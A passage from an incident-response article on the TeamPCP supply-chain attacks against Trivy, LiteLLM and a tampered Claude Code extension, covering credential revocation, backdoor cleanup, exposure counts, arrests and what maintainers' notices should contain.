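Deleting a leaked key from a repository does not stop the key from working. The service that issued the key will keep accepting it until someone revokes it, so anyone who copied it can still use it, as LiteLLM learned from the master key it removed in May but never revoked.

Creating a new token can leave the old one valid. Many services allow several tokens at once so that a team can switch its programs over without interruption. The team then has to revoke the old token separately and send a harmless request with it from a clean machine to confirm that the service refuses it.

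A third mistake is to replace tokens one at a time while the attacker still has access. Suppose the attacker holds token A, which can read a company's stored secrets, and token B, which publishes its packages. At 10:00 the team replaces B and saves the new token in the same store. At 10:05 the attacker uses A to read it. The team replaces A at 11:00, but the attacker can still publish packages with the new B.

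The Trivy team replaced its tokens in stages. *TeamPCP Part II* (pipebreach, 2026) calls this a "non-atomic rotation" and says it kept the attackers' access open for 18 days.

LiteLLM avoided this in October by cutting off access first. Jensen and Wang report that once the company suspected its GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attackers had not reached. It also locked its public registries and began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, even where it had no evidence of theft. Two days later, the company expected to resume releasing software by the end of the day. For most companies, a pause of that length does much less harm than a second malicious release.

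If a company can't stop everything at once, it should start with credentials that can read or create others, such as an organisation owner's token or the administrator key of a secrets store. Each kind needs its own checks:

| Credential | What can survive its replacement | What to look for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | The old token, and any SSH keys or members the attacker added | New workflows, branches and repositories |
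| Publish token | Other tokens for the same package | Releases that nobody planned |
| Cloud key | A second active key, temporary sessions, and users the attacker created | New users, unusual regions, requests to AI models |
| AI provider key in a gateway | The provider key itself, if the company replaces only its staff's gateway keys | Unexpected spending and changed server addresses |

The last row matters for LiteLLM because the October malware copied provider keys from the gateway's database. According to Cornelißen, it also took passwords saved in browsers and requested the temporary credentials that cloud platforms issue to their servers. An inventory limited to `.env` files would miss all of these. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) advises teams to review every credential, MCP connection and other service that a compromised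 gateway could access.

### What the Claude Code extension left behind

After the attack on Cursor's store, developers who simply uninstalled the tampered Claude Code extension could still have three kinds of leftover on their machines:

| Leftover | On a Mac | On Windows |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's SSH key | In the user's `authorized_keys` file, which lists the keys that may log in | In the user's file or a separate one for administrators |
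| An automatic start | A LaunchAgent, which starts a program when the user logs in | A scheduled task, or a script in the Startup folder if that failed |
| The connection to the attacker | A background script that retried about once a minute | The same |

Cursor's check searches the `authorized_keys` files for `svc-telemetry`, the label the attacker gave the key. If it finds the label, the user should isolate the machine and run Cursor's clean-up script, which removes the extension, the key and the automatic start, and closes any connection still running. The script reports an error if anything remains, so a company can run it on hundreds of laptops and investigate only the failures. On a Mac, the affected user must run it from their own account, while the Windows version needs administrator rights.

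If the check doesn't find the key, it prints that the machine is "not impacted". The machine may still have been compromised, because an intruder who used the backdoor could have deleted the key. A careful user would also check whether the editor installed or updated the Claude Code extension from Cursor's store on 29 October.

Cursor's notice of 29 October is also inconsistent about whether the extension managed to add the key. One passage lists adding the key among steps that would usually fail, and another says the extension adds the key even where it cannot turn on SSH. The second is more likely, because a program can edit its own user's list of keys without administrator rights, and Cursor's check would otherwise be useless.

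Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, so the leftover scripts have nothing to connect to. The key still has to be removed, because its owner could try to log in to any machine that accepts SSH connections from outside.

### Cleaning or rebuilding

A clean-up script can remove only what its author knows about. If nobody could have used the backdoor, as on a Mac that never had remote login turned on, the script is probably enough. If somebody may have logged in, rebuilding the machine is safer, because the intruder could have installed anything. Files copied back from the old machine need checking, especially agent settings and editor tasks, which can start the malware again.

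After the October LiteLLM attack, users had to delete the two malicious startup files before reinstalling a safe version, 1.106.2, because pip is itself a Python program and starting it would have run the malware again. The malware in the March LiteLLM attack could install a background service, and Corgea recommends searching for one called "System Telemetry Service". Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* found that this malware could also persist in Kubernetes clusters, so rebuilding one infected laptop might not have been enough to remove it.

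### What thieves did with the March credentials

Assured (2026) reports that Wiz saw attackers test the secrets from March and then use them to explore Amazon accounts, abuse GitHub workflows, run commands inside containers and steal more data. In some cases the exploration began within 24 hours. Teams should examine activity from the moment of exposure, even if they have replaced every key, because attackers may have created a new user or copied a repository before the replacement.

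Three organisations are documented victims of the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, according to The Hacker News (2026):

- Checkmarx, a security company, said that attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious software.
- Mercor said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained the unauthorised activity.
- The European Commission lost about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from an Amazon cloud account. CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy.

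Only Mercor's case came through LiteLLM itself. Trend Micro traces the attack chain one step further, from the Checkmarx tools tampered with in April to stolen npm tokens and the malicious version of Bitwarden's program.

### What the figure of 434,000 counts

In August 2026, CloudSEK announced that the campaign had potentially exposed about 434,000 build pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations. Neither number measures the damage from the LiteLLM attack, although many reports presented them that way, including CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*.

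CloudSEK worked from files the attackers had captured, which it obtained from confidential sources. It told The Hacker News that the 434,000 are captured files and data thefts, and that it had not removed duplicates to count separate pipelines or jobs. One pipeline that ran the tampered scanner 50 times could therefore have produced 50 files. CloudSEK's article of 16 August still refers to "potentially exposed CI/CD pipelines".

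CloudSEK matched files to organisations mainly by the machine's name and the email domains of the people who wrote the code. It rated a match "High" only if the organisation's own domain appeared in the file, while the name of a repository's owner was enough only for "Medium". CloudSEK also worked out the owner again from the captured logs, and says it withheld a result if the two disagreed. These are sensible precautions, though a contractor's email address can still point to the wrong company. Infostealers warns that investigators have to look beyond such surface details to the infrastructure a file came from.

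| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | About 434,000 files, over 2,500 organisations | Captured files, with organisations rated High or Medium |
| Hudson Rock, a security company | 433,909 files, 2,488 corporate domains | A 153-gigabyte archive, including 118,829 records from build machines |
| StepSecurity | 78,330 different secrets, 2,186 organisations | Its own analysis of CloudSEK's data for 19 to 24 March |
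| Australian police | Over 500,000 credentials, over 1,000 organisations | The group's whole campaign |

The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports Hudson Rock's count, and *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) gives StepSecurity's. If Hudson Rock sorted the files correctly, only about 27% were records from build machines, which is another reason not to treat 434,000 as the number of pipelines. The counts of organisations could differ because one company may own several domains, or because analysts differed on which weaker matches to include. The police figures cover a longer period and were also estimates.

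LiteLLM's share of the damage was probably much smaller. The archive covers five days, and the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared only on the last day. SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations were already in the data before then, mostly because of Trivy. That leaves roughly 125 of 2,500 organisations that first appeared with LiteLLM. This is not a count of LiteLLM's victims, because some of the other organisations may have lost more credentials through LiteLLM and the archive may be incomplete.

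In Kurmi's breakdown, Amazon keys came from 320 organisations, personal GitHub tokens from 183 and OpenAI keys from 157. The most common type, from 999 organisations, was a signed token that often expires quickly, so a raw total overstates what a thief could still use in August. GitLab users were the largest group, with 1,064 organisations against 618 for GitHub. The moved tags affected only GitHub workflows, so the GitLab users had probably run the tampered scanner program or its Docker image. Kurmi's company sells protection for build pipelines, and Kurmi's article recommends its products at length, but others can examine the data behind these counts.

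### The arrests and the credentials still in circulation

On 26 August 2026, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, over their alleged roles in TeamPCP. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports a combined 14 charges, including unauthorised changes to data and dealing with the proceeds of crime. Police describe both men as "principal participants" whom the group paid in cryptocurrency, but no court has tested the allegations.

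Vicens (2026), in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*, writes that the police and the FBI had been investigating in parallel since April, after tips from several security companies. Police are still examining the devices they seized and have not ruled out more arrests. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, describes TeamPCP as a community of skilled individuals with one centre of gravity. If that is right, the group may survive the loss of two members. The arrests also do not invalidate any stolen passwords.

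The FBI's advisory *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), published on 2 July, warned victims to treat stolen data and credentials as a "persistent risk" because criminals allied with the group would probably use them long afterwards. The group also threatened to publish stolen data. By August the archive had spread further, since CloudSEK and Hudson Rock had both studied the captured files. A company that removed LiteLLM in March but kept the same cloud keys was therefore still in danger after the arrests.

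The FBI recommends replacing all pipeline secrets, publish tokens and cloud credentials that were accessible during the attacks. Victims should keep the names and versions of affected packages, pipeline and network logs, a list of possibly exposed credentials, and any ransom messages. The FBI also suggests searching a company's GitHub organisation for repositories called `tpcp-docs` or `docs-tpcp`, which the malware created to store stolen data. According to Aqua's advisory, the malware added more characters after `tpcp-docs-`, so a search for the exact name can miss them. The malware usually sent the data elsewhere, so an empty result is weak evidence that no data was stolen.

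### What maintainers owe their users

Users can follow these steps only if the maintainer of the compromised tool tells them what to look for. A useful notice includes:

- every affected version, package name and Docker label, with the checksums of the malicious files
- the exact start and end times in UTC, separately for each registry or store
- the sources that were unaffected, and a version that is safe to install
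- what the malware does, what it leaves behind, and how to remove it
- a dated list of corrections.

Advisory identifiers also help, because many companies rely on scanners that match installed packages against public databases. On 25 March, the day after the first LiteLLM attack, Schaumann (2026) sent the identifiers from GitHub's and PyPI's databases to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. LiteLLM did not get its own number in the CVE list of vulnerabilities. By 12 August the entry for Trivy, CVE-2026-33634, also covered the two malicious LiteLLM versions, but someone who never used Trivy might not have thought to look there.

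Maintainers often have to publish before they know what happened, and some of what they write will be wrong. In its first notice of the March attack, LiteLLM suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. In its early updates in October, it said that attackers had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. On 23 October Jensen and Wang replaced that account with the one about the unrevoked master key, and admitted that some earlier updates had been inaccurate or incomplete. They also told readers which article to rely on now, so users did not have to choose between conflicting versions.

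LiteLLM underestimated how long the malicious versions were available in March, putting it at about 40 minutes. On the day of the attack, Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reported that they had been available for at least two hours, which fits PyPI's later measurement. The Hacker News and Corgea were still repeating LiteLLM's figure in August. Anyone who relied on that figure and overlooked LiteLLM's advice to check a longer period would have wrongly cleared a machine that installed the package at noon UTC.
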